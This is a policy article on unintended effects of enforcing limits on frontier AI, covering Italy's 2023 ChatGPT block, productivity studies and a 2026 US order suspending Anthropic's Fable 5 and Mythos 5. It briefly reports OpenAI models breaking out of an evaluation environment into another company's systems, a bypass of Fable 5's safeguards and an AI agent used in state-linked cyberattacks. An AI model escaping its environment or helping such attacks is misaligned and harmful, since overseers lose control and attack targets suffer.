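# Unintended effects of enforcing limits on frontier AI from outside

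## What external enforcement is and how it can go wrong

External enforcement of limits on frontier AI is the practice by which governments or other outside bodies make an AI developer, or a state, keep to a limit on its most capable systems. They do so by order, by penalty, by cutting off supplies or by force. The results can reach well beyond the aim. When the US Department of Commerce told the company Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain a licence before giving foreigners its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality and switched the models off for everyone, Americans included, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?*

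There is a serious case for enforcement. A developer that holds back a dangerous model loses sales, which a less careful rival can pick up, and most of the people it protects pay it nothing. States face the same problem. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a voluntary halt at some danger threshold would not hold, because armed forces want the hazardous abilities that would trigger it and neither side could check the other for secret work. AI systems have already been used to do harm. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

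### What the terms cover

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Woodward and Rogoyski give Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, SpaceXAI's Grok and Google's Gemini as examples. The definition is relative, but lawmakers need a fixed threshold. A US rule of January 2025 set one at 10^26 computing operations in training, though the next administration rescinded the rule that May. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so two years later a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using roughly an eighth as many and fall below the threshold.

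Deployment means making a trained model available for use. A developer can run the model on its own or rented computers and sell access, or it can release an open-weight model by publishing the trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download. A developer can quickly shut down a service, but nobody can recall weights that other people have copied. Staff also use models inside the company before release, which a limit on release does not restrict. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an evaluation environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

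A limit is a rule about which models a developer may train and which it may deploy, to whom and with which safeguards. A developer can include such a rule in its own safety policy, but enforcement is external only when someone outside the developer can penalize or prevent violations.

### The instruments, in order of force

Fines are the mildest instrument. They work against firms with revenue or assets within a regulator's reach, but hardly at all against states. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. But a fine leaves the model in use, and a rich developer may treat it as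 the price of breaking the rules.

An order to withdraw a model takes it away from its users. To issue one, the enforcer needs legal authority over the developer or over its sales in some territory. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the European Commission may "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. It may first open a dialogue with the provider, and it can make any safeguards the provider offers there binding. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalls after incidents with OpenAI's agents, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission's first formal step, in late August, was much milder. It sent out requests for information, including to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed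 summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Through denial of supplies, a government can limit a foreign developer outside its authority by forbidding suppliers within its authority to sell that developer chips, software or cloud computing. The target can be a single firm or a whole country. The usual legal form is an export control, which requires a government licence before giving foreign persons access to a good, software or technology. The United States has applied tighter controls of this kind to advanced chips bound for China since October 2022. The June 2026 order was also based on export law, but it barred foreign users from a running service and did not restrict the developer's own supplies. For Anthropic, a domestic firm, it worked like an order to withdraw.

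States use sabotage and military attack against other states, or against firms that another state protects. A government rarely needs them at home, where it can send the police. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation from spying to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers spoil a training run. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment. The next steps are open cyberattacks on the cooling systems or power plants of data centres, and then physical strikes on the data centres themselves, which the paper describes as likely unnecessary. Air strikes on nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran are the obvious comparison. The final step is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

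### Four unintended effects

An unintended effect is a consequence of enforcement that is no part of its stated aim, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

Enforcement can harm bystanders, meaning people and firms that broke no rule. In June 2026, companies that had built the two models into their work had to stop mid-task, and those that used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same moment. Woodward and Rogoyski also point to a slower loss, in which a country without access to the best models cannot use them to find flaws in its own software, while its attackers may still have something nearly as good.

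Displacement occurs when a restricted activity moves to another provider, place, method or time. For example, users might switch to a rival's model, a developer might train in another country or find a technique that needs fewer of the controlled chips, or those affected might wait for the restriction to lapse.

Militarisation is the shift of a technology and its governance towards military purposes, secrecy and armed threats. A government that fears a strike on its data centres has reason to bury them, hide them or place them under military command. Researchers who work in secret can share less of what they learn about safety.

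Power concentration means that a few actors gain more control. The enforcer may gain control because it decides who regains access and on what terms. Woodward and Rogoyski expect states to face demands, such as limits on technology cooperation with China, in return for continued supply. Surviving firms may gain the customers of those that withdrew. The rulers of a country under embargo may gain control by rationing whatever still gets through.

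These effects can reinforce one another, as when displaced users all move to one surviving firm. They can also work against each other. If users scatter to many open-weight models, no single supplier gains much control, but misuse becomes harder to detect.

### Foreseen costs and the missing comparison

An effect can be unintended even when people fully expect it. A doctor who prescribes a strong drug knows it has side effects but prescribes it because the disease is worse. Similarly, officials who shut down a model know that honest customers will lose it too. Calling that loss unintended means that it wasn't part of what the officials were trying to achieve, and leaves open whether they are to blame for it.

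The doctrine of double effect holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect that they may not cause as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* contrasts a pilot who bombs a military target, expecting civilian deaths, with one who kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve. The first pilot may attack only if the good is in proportion to the harm, and he must look for less harmful ways to achieve it, even at some extra risk. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator might owe users a few days' notice before a shutdown, even though the delay adds risk.

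The doctrine also shows when the word "unintended" doesn't apply. If a government imposes an embargo so that a hungry population will turn on its rulers, the hunger is a means to that end, so it is intended. People's sympathies also affect how they use the word. In research by Joshua Knobe, people more readily called a result intentional when they disapproved of it. Tying the definition to the stated aim avoids guesswork about motives, but it means that a gain for a government's own firms can count as unintended even if the government privately hoped for it.

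A cost means little until it is compared with what would have happened without the enforcement (the counterfactual), including the harm the limit prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limit costs bystanders $600 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected benefit is $1 billion a year, so the limit is worth having. If the limit lowers the chance only to 1.5 per cent, the expected benefit is $500 million and the limit costs more than it saves. Nobody can directly observe that difference of half a percentage point. In most years no disaster would have happened anyway, so people see only the $600 million cost. Enforcers can abuse the same uncertainty by claiming credit for every disaster that doesn't happen.

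### Chokepoints, and why coercion invites exit

Denying supplies hurts a target only if it cannot easily buy elsewhere. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how this kind of dependence arises. It treats parts of the world economy as networks of connected nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, and some services grow more valuable as more people use them, so a few nodes become hubs that others can hardly avoid. Firms built these hubs for profit and efficiency, but a state with authority over a hub can use it to put pressure on others. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage that such a position gives.

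Farrell and Newman call the power to cut others off from a hub the chokepoint effect. They call the power to watch what passes through it the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. To use either power, a state needs both authority over the hub and suitable institutions at home. In financial messaging, the United States and its European allies could together use both. On the internet, the United States could watch, with the help of firms on its soil and its surveillance laws, but it had no legal means to make those firms shut others out. The oil market has many sellers, so it has no single point to control.

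Cutting states off from a network tends to weaken the power to do so. States stay in a network as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and a cut-off increases the expected drawbacks for the target and for anyone who might be next. After the United States excluded the Chinese firm ZTE from global supply chains, the Chinese government appears to have rethought its reliance on foreign chips. Russia reacted similarly to Western threats to cut it off from the payment-messaging service SWIFT. Farrell and Newman think losing allies would damage American power more, because European states control important nodes or could credibly build alternatives. Satellite navigation partly supports this view. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal in a crisis. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, that possibility was enough for the Europeans to pay for their own system, Galileo,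 and for Russia and China to invest in GLONASS and BeiDou. Together the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply the argument to AI: "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." The comparison is inexact in places. The hub in AI is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them, and few states could build their own alternative, as Europe did with Galileo. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and Woodward and Rogoyski see no other state on a credible path to independent frontier capability. For most countries, exit therefore means switching to another supplier's model, quite possibly a Chinese open-weight one. The enforcer then loses both its leverage over those users and its ability to monitor them. Anthropic could detect the spies of 2025 because they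 worked through its own service, but a developer can't see what people do with weights they have downloaded.

### When displacement undoes the limit

Whether exit defeats the purpose of a limit depends on where the activity goes. Let h be the harm rate of the restricted model, meaning the average harm per unit of use. After enforcement, a share s_i of that use moves to substitute i, which has harm rate h_i, and the rest stops. Harm falls only when

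Σ (s_i × h_i) < h

In an invented example, the restricted model has a harm rate of h = 2. If 60 per cent of its use moves to a substitute with a harm rate of 1, 10 per cent moves to one with a rate of 5 and the remaining 30 per cent stops, the sum is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.1, so harm falls by almost half. If 30 per cent moves to the more dangerous substitute instead, the sum is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.1, and harm rises even though most users now have a safer model and a tenth of the use has stopped. With 60 per cent going to the safer substitute, harm rises when more than 28 per cent goes to the dangerous one. Harm can rise only if at least one substitute is worse than the restricted model.

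Real harm rates are hard to measure because they depend on what a model can do, what it refuses to do and who is using it. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated break-in to a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, which the testers ran with their system-level safeguards off. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Because it was both less capable and weakly safeguarded, such scores alone are not enough to tell whether its h_i is above or below the h of a closed model with its safeguards on.

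The condition also leaves out some effects. People with criminal plans may have the strongest reasons to move to a substitute, so a small share of displaced use can account for most of the harm. New customers also bring the substitute money for improvement, which may change its harm rate. And the formula counts only harm, so it excludes the value that honest users lose.

To estimate such losses from real events, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one country blocks a chatbot and its programmers' weekly output falls from 100 units to 90, while output in a neighbouring country without a block rises from 80 to 84. The estimated effect is (90 − 100) − (84 − 80) = −14 units, which combines the ten units lost with the four that the programmers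 would otherwise have gained. In this simplest case, the four averages are enough to calculate the estimate, as *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) explains. The estimate assumes parallel trends, which *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) defines as the two groups' averages following parallel paths in the absence of the treatment. Nobody can observe the path that the country with the block would have followed without it. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, applied newer versions of the method to analyses from 116 economics papers and found that the estimated effect changed sign in only 12 to 15 per cent of comparisons, but that exercise does not test for parallel trends. Displacement is a particular danger here, because if the block causes programming work to move next door, the neighbour's output rises too and the method overstates the damage.

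## Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users for four weeks. People in neighbouring countries kept their access, which gave economists a comparison group for difference-in-differences studies. Although the order concerned privacy rather than dangerous abilities, the case offers early evidence of the harm done by suddenly cutting off a frontier model, because the order took users by surprise and the paid version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4, then one of the most capable models available.

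### The order and the terms for lifting it

The case began on 20 March, when a software fault let some users see the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI confirmed that the fault might also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened an inquiry, and its president issued the order alone under an urgent procedure. The Garante's later *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out the grounds for the order. OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected, many of whom had never used ChatGPT, and it appeared to have no legal basis for training models on those data. ChatGPT also produced some false information about real people. OpenAI meant the service for people over 13 but did not check users' ages.

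OpenAI carried out the block itself. It showed visitors with Italian internet addresses a message, reproduced in ISACA's *AI Systems Training Pause Sought*, that it had disabled ChatGPT "at the request of the Italian Garante", the country's data protection authority. OpenAI's managers met the Garante's panel by video link on 5 April. Six days later, the panel set nine conditions in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The block would lapse once OpenAI met the first seven, which it had to do by 30 April. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met them, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day.

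OpenAI had published a notice on how it used personal data in training and given Europeans a form to object to that use or request deletion. Users could keep their own chats out of training. The Garante had ruled out the company's contract with its users as the legal basis for training, leaving consent or "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent. OpenAI chose legitimate interest. New users had to enter a date of birth. Anyone who gave an age under 13 could not open an account, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent agreed. Some of the changes also applied elsewhere in Europe and beyond, ANSA (2023) reported, citing the authority's statement.

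These changes were real but weaker than the list suggests. OpenAI could not reliably correct false statements about a person, so it offered deletion and said it was still researching the problem. A child could get past the age check by typing a false date of birth. In September 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that it would hand age verification to an outside firm, Yoti, which would examine identity documents or estimate age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years. The last condition was a publicity campaign agreed with the Garante. OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers and gave an interview to one of them without consulting the Garante, which objected strongly.

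### The fine and its annulment

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had failed to report the March 2023 breach, identify a legal basis before it began training, inform people adequately, check users' ages or run the required campaign. It also ordered the company to inform the public for six months on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the Garante's decision without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law. It accepted the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante had no power to decide the case, and did not examine the rest. Under the "one-stop-shop" rule in EU privacy law, a company answers to the authority of the member state where it has its main European base for data processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no base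 in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its base on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had notified the company of the charges. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then, and it sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge held that jurisdiction depended on the date of the final decision, whatever the type of breach, and that the Garante should have handed over the whole case.

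*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique on the European Law Blog, disputes this reasoning. It argues that Ireland's power comes from OpenAI's presence there, which began after the disputed conduct. If Ireland can't punish that conduct either, nobody can, and other companies could escape pending fines by opening an office in time. The judge noted that a national authority may still take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people. An authority in the Garante's position can therefore still impose a sudden block, but may not be able to finish the slower proceedings that would test whether the block was justified.

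No other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by then, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and the Garante could still appeal.

### What happened to programmers' output

While the block was still in force, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) estimated its effect on programmers in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They collected hourly records for 8,193 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with 1,786 of the users in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. Their preferred measure was releases, which are finished versions of programs published for others to download. They compared the Monday and Tuesday before the block began with the Monday and Tuesday after it began.

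Among Italian users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the comparison group. That is about half the average chance of 2.4 per cent. Over the next three working days the estimated fall was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

This estimate is the source of the claim that the block halved Italian programmers' output. The same table gives eight estimates for those first two days, for four measures and two groups of users, and only this one is statistically significant. Total activity on GitHub did not fall. Users who listed no organisation showed no clear effect on any measure. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about a tenth to one of about nine tenths.

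Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that Italians were getting round the block. They compared Italy with a synthetic control, an estimate of Italy without the block based on data from other EU countries. Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 0 to 100 index on the first working day, and by an average of about 21 points over the week. Use of one access route to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9 per cent, while use of the standard route barely changed.

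"The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology" infers that programmers lost two days finding a way around the block and then went back to work. The timing fits, but the GitHub records do not show who used ChatGPT or who bypassed the block, and the search and Tor data cover the whole country rather than programmers specifically. If the inference is right, the block displaced programmers to another route into the same service. The block gave no privacy protection to anyone who reached ChatGPT through a foreign address, because OpenAI went on processing their data as before.

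### The revised study

Fourteen months later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used a different sample, different measures and a different way of grouping users.

| | April 2023 version | June 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | 36,358 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain |
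| Working days compared | Two before, two after | Four before, four after |
| Main measures | Releases | Any productive action, closed issues, accepted edits |
| Users grouped by | Listed organisation | Age of GitHub account |
| Main result | Releases down by about half for two days among users with an organisation | No clear overall change in output, but more and better output from less experienced users |

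Across all users, the chance of any output on a given day rose by 0.6 percentage points from an average of 23 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant. Less experienced users, defined as those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. Their chance of any output rose by 1.9 points, and by about a tenth of its usual level in the first two days. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed edits. Experienced users produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues, which are the bug reports and small tasks attached to a project. Their daily chance of closing one fell by 0.8 points from an average of 2 per cent, though this estimate is only weakly significant.

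One explanation is that ChatGPT's mistakes wasted more of beginners' time than its help saved. The paper cites a test in which ChatGPT answered 52 per cent of 517 programming questions incorrectly and users overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. Experienced programmers would catch more of these errors and could use ChatGPT for routine repairs. ChatGPT may also have distracted people, which Kreitmeir and Raschky could not rule out.

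The gain for beginners is also uncertain. The economists reran their analysis as if the block had begun a week earlier, and most measures showed no effect, as expected. But the rate at which project owners accepted Italian users' edits fell by a statistically significant 0.7 points that week, and the rate for less experienced users fell by a similar amount. That week was also the baseline for the real comparison, so part of the later rise may have been a return to normal. The same check on the weeks before Easter 2022 found no such change. After the block, the time between less experienced users' first and last recorded actions of the day grew by about eight minutes. Some of their extra output may therefore have come from longer working days, although people who do more on GitHub tend to show a longer span anyway.

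The later paper doesn't refute the 50 per cent figure, because it doesn't report releases separately among its main results, but it does show that the figure can't represent programmers' output in general. A fair citation would say that the figure describes a rare event over two days among users with a listed organisation, and that a broader measure in a larger sample showed no overall loss. Neither version of the paper can be used to predict what programmers would lose today, because the models of 2023 were much weaker than Fable 5. A separate study of developers covers Fable 5's removal in June 2026.

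### Analysts and investors

Financial analysts seem to have lost more than programmers did. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The comparison is strong because news about a company reaches both groups. Judging by software that detects machine-written text, the Italian analysts used less AI during the block. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign ones. So the block reduced AI use in at least one profession, despite the ways around it. But some of the gap in forecasts may reflect work that shifted to foreign analysts.

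In an earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the same team found that bid-ask spreads widened during the block. The spread is the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share, and it tends to grow when some traders fear that others know more. Spreads widened most for companies with few analysts, institutional investors and foreign shareholders. Investors in such companies have little professional research to rely on and may have been using ChatGPT to make sense of company reports.

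The team also matched Italian firms with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed on the stock market by about 8.7 per cent during the block, according to a summary by the investment firm Mirova. That is a very large effect for the loss of one chatbot for four weeks, but it measures share prices, which reflect expected future profits, rather than output. Investors in early April could not know that the block would end within the month or that other countries would not copy it. The figure probably includes fear of further regulation, and perhaps unrelated news that affected the same firms.

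### DeepSeek: a block without a return

Italy's 2025 action against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek began in a similar way but did not lead to a settlement. The Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force in March 2026 and attributed it to DeepSeek's failure to engage with EU privacy law. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered to meet the Garante within four days of the 2023 order. A block works as a bargaining tool only if the company wants the market enough to negotiate. Otherwise, Italian users lose the service without gaining better privacy terms. The ban also does not reach downloaded copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models.

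### Whether the privacy gains justified the disruption

Savat (2023) reports in *A cautionary tale* that Bertomeu criticised the Garante for acting without consulting those affected or their elected representatives, and argued that regulators should weigh costs and benefits before they act. The Cross-Border Data Forum views the outcome more favourably, crediting the block with concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. It argues that OpenAI would not have made these changes voluntarily.

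OpenAI would probably have made some of the changes without the block, but later. It had drafted an assessment of ChatGPT's privacy risks in February 2023, and by its own account it set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March, six days before the order. Several other European authorities also opened inquiries that spring. The block's clearest achievement was to speed up the changes, since OpenAI met seven conditions within 17 days of receiving them.

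The harm lasted about four weeks, apart from any longer-term damage to investors' confidence, while the notice and the opt-out forms remained and served people well beyond Italy. Even a modest yearly benefit from them could outweigh a short disruption that left programmers' overall output roughly unchanged. But the forms protect only people who know about them and use them, and children could pass the age check by lying about their age.

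The Garante cut off ChatGPT first and published its detailed conditions 12 days later. If it had sent the conditions first, with a deadline and the threat of a block, it might have obtained the same changes while Italians kept using the service. The argument for acting at once was that OpenAI was collecting more personal data every day, and that a company with no office in the EU might have ignored a threat. OpenAI's quick offer to meet suggests that it would have taken a threat seriously, though it made that offer only after the order had taken effect.

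## The June 2026 US order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Department of Commerce issued a licensing order that led the company to switch both off worldwide. The government cited national security. Unlike Italy's block on ChatGPT, which applied only within Italy, the order applied to foreigners wherever they lived, including in the United States.

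### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on 9 June, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic built Fable 5 for the public and set it to block most requests that could help a hacker. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, which gives vetted companies and agencies access so they can find and repair flaws in their own software.

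The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours and kept its older models running. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, and all the partners were American.

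Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer, because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported method of bypassing the safeguards in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and Anthropic passes these to its weaker model, Opus 4.8. Until 7 July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to pay for it with separate credits.

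### How a rule about foreigners reached everyone

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, as OpenAI had blocked Italian ones. The order covered a Canadian programmer working in California, but not an American on holiday in Rome. Anthropic would have had to check each user's nationality, but the order took effect at once.

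Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too. Rozenshtein notes that such a rule can shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that a ban on foreigners excludes most engineers at American AI companies, because up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at the leading ones were born abroad. That figure overstates the effect, since many people born abroad have become US citizens or permanent residents, whom export rules do not treat as foreign.

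Commerce could have avoided part of the shutdown. Mythos 5 had few users, all organisations that Anthropic had already vetted, so the department could have included the 26 June exemption in its first letter. For Fable 5, a few weeks' notice might have given Anthropic time to verify some American customers. The order also created work for companies it did not name. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed their own controls on users' nationality.

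### What was new in law

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. The department had used the same tool to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is the power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

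Export controls had never applied to the use of a running AI model. The US rule of January 2025 would have covered model weights, but a customer of Fable 5 receives only answers from Anthropic's computers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked the power to control it.

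Two arguments support the government's reading. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, points out that the controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. Rozenshtein argues more narrowly that an answer that helps a foreigner build a cyberattack could count as an export, even if ordinary use of the model does not. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and software for cyberattacks can be such an item.

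That argument justifies a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block the dangerous answers. It also fits poorly with an order that covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies, because the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries. Before the controls ended, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn them, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

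### Two accounts of the danger

The government did not publish the letter or the evidence behind it. Outsiders know its side mainly through Rozenshtein's report of an account by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. In his account, the order was a last resort against a company that put its product before safety. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

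The worry was reasonable in principle. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only the safeguards kept the general public from using those abilities, so a serious failure of the safeguards would have made the abilities available to anyone with an account.

Anthropic disputes that such a failure occurred, though it had a new product to defend and was in a separate legal fight with the Pentagon. It said the researchers had found a narrow gap that exposed a few simple, already known flaws. When it later tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic added that government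 and outside testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Neither of its statements mentions the request Sacks described, to fix or withdraw the model.

Anthropic's comparison addresses only part of the government's concern. It indicates that the researchers could have got the same results elsewhere, but a more determined attacker might have got more from Fable 5 than from other models. If the comparison is accurate, though, the order gave little protection against the behaviour that prompted it, because anyone cut off from Fable 5 could use several models that stayed on sale.

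A limit on foreigners was also an odd remedy for faulty safeguards, which American criminals could exploit just as easily. The limit would make more sense if officials mainly feared foreign spies. Tech Policy Press mentions a report, based on a single source, that officials were worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos and might copy the model.

Lifting the controls did not settle whether the shutdown had been necessary. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The government could say that the new classifier had removed a real danger, but Anthropic could reply that a small repair had been enough all along and that the government could have asked for it while the model kept running.

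### What programmers lost

The shutdown gave researchers an unusually clean test of what a frontier model is worth to its users, because it removed one model from everybody on a date that no user chose. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used it to study programmers who work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The tool can add a line naming the model involved to a programmer's work. Hua collected pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, from GitHub. Merging a pull request means accepting its changes into the program.

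The affected group was 297 developers who had opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in the three days before the shutdown. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 in the same weeks and never named Fable 5. Before the release, the two groups proposed and merged similar numbers of changes.

Hua's main measure was the share of pull requests merged within seven days, estimated with this difference-in-differences model:

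Y_it = α_i + γ_t + β₀P0_it + β₁P1_it + β₃P3_it + ε_it

Y_it is 1 if developer i's pull request from day t was merged within seven days, and 0 otherwise. α_i captures each developer's usual merge rate, γ_t captures anything that affected all developers on the same day, and ε_it is the remaining error. P0, P1 and P3 mark the affected group's pull requests from before the release, from Fable 5's first three days and from the two weeks after its return. The shutdown is the baseline, so the average (β₁ + β₃)/2 measures how much higher the merge rate was when developers had access to Fable 5.

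It was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The result is consistent with no effect, and makes a loss of more than about 4 points unlikely. As a check, Hua compared the weeks before the release with the shutdown, when nobody had Fable 5 in either period. The difference was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which shows no clear sign that the groups were diverging, although the interval is wide.

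Most of the affected developers' work moved to Opus 4.8. While Fable 5 was available, 82 per cent of their pull requests named it. During the shutdown, under 1 per cent did, and 75 per cent named Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 scores 69.2 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, and that Fable 5 scores 80.0 per cent. Hua suggests that the gap did not matter because developers mostly give the models tasks that Opus 4.8 can do.

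Developers with access to Fable 5 did not use it for everything, so the effect on pull requests that did use it may be larger. Hua estimates that effect at 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. Only one of the many alternative calculations gave a statistically significant result, a merge rate 3.6 points higher with access (0.1 to 7.1). That calculation included all the developers' pull requests, whether or not they named a model, and weighted each developer equally. One significant result among so many could easily be chance, but it is still possible that losing access modestly lowered the typical developer's merge rate.

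The affected developers did not open fewer pull requests during the shutdown either. They averaged 4.8 a day before the release, 5.0 during the shutdown and 5.2 afterwards, though Hua had no reliable comparison group for these counts. Results were similar for five upgrades to other Claude models in 2026. Among 1,208 developers who switched to the newer model, the merge rate changed by −0.9 percentage points (−1.9 to +0.2).

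A merge is a weak measure of good work, however. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who opened the pull request also merged it in 95 per cent of cases, and 90 per cent had no approval from another account. A merge therefore shows that the developer thought the job was finished, but not how long it took or whether the code was sound. Developers also merged more than nine in ten pull requests whichever model they used, which left little room for a better model to raise the rate.

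The sample is also narrow, because Hua could identify the model only when a pull request's public description named it, as about 1 per cent of merged Claude Code pull requests do. The study covers only Claude Code users, so it can't show what happened to people who used other tools, or which tool a developer used when no Claude line appeared.

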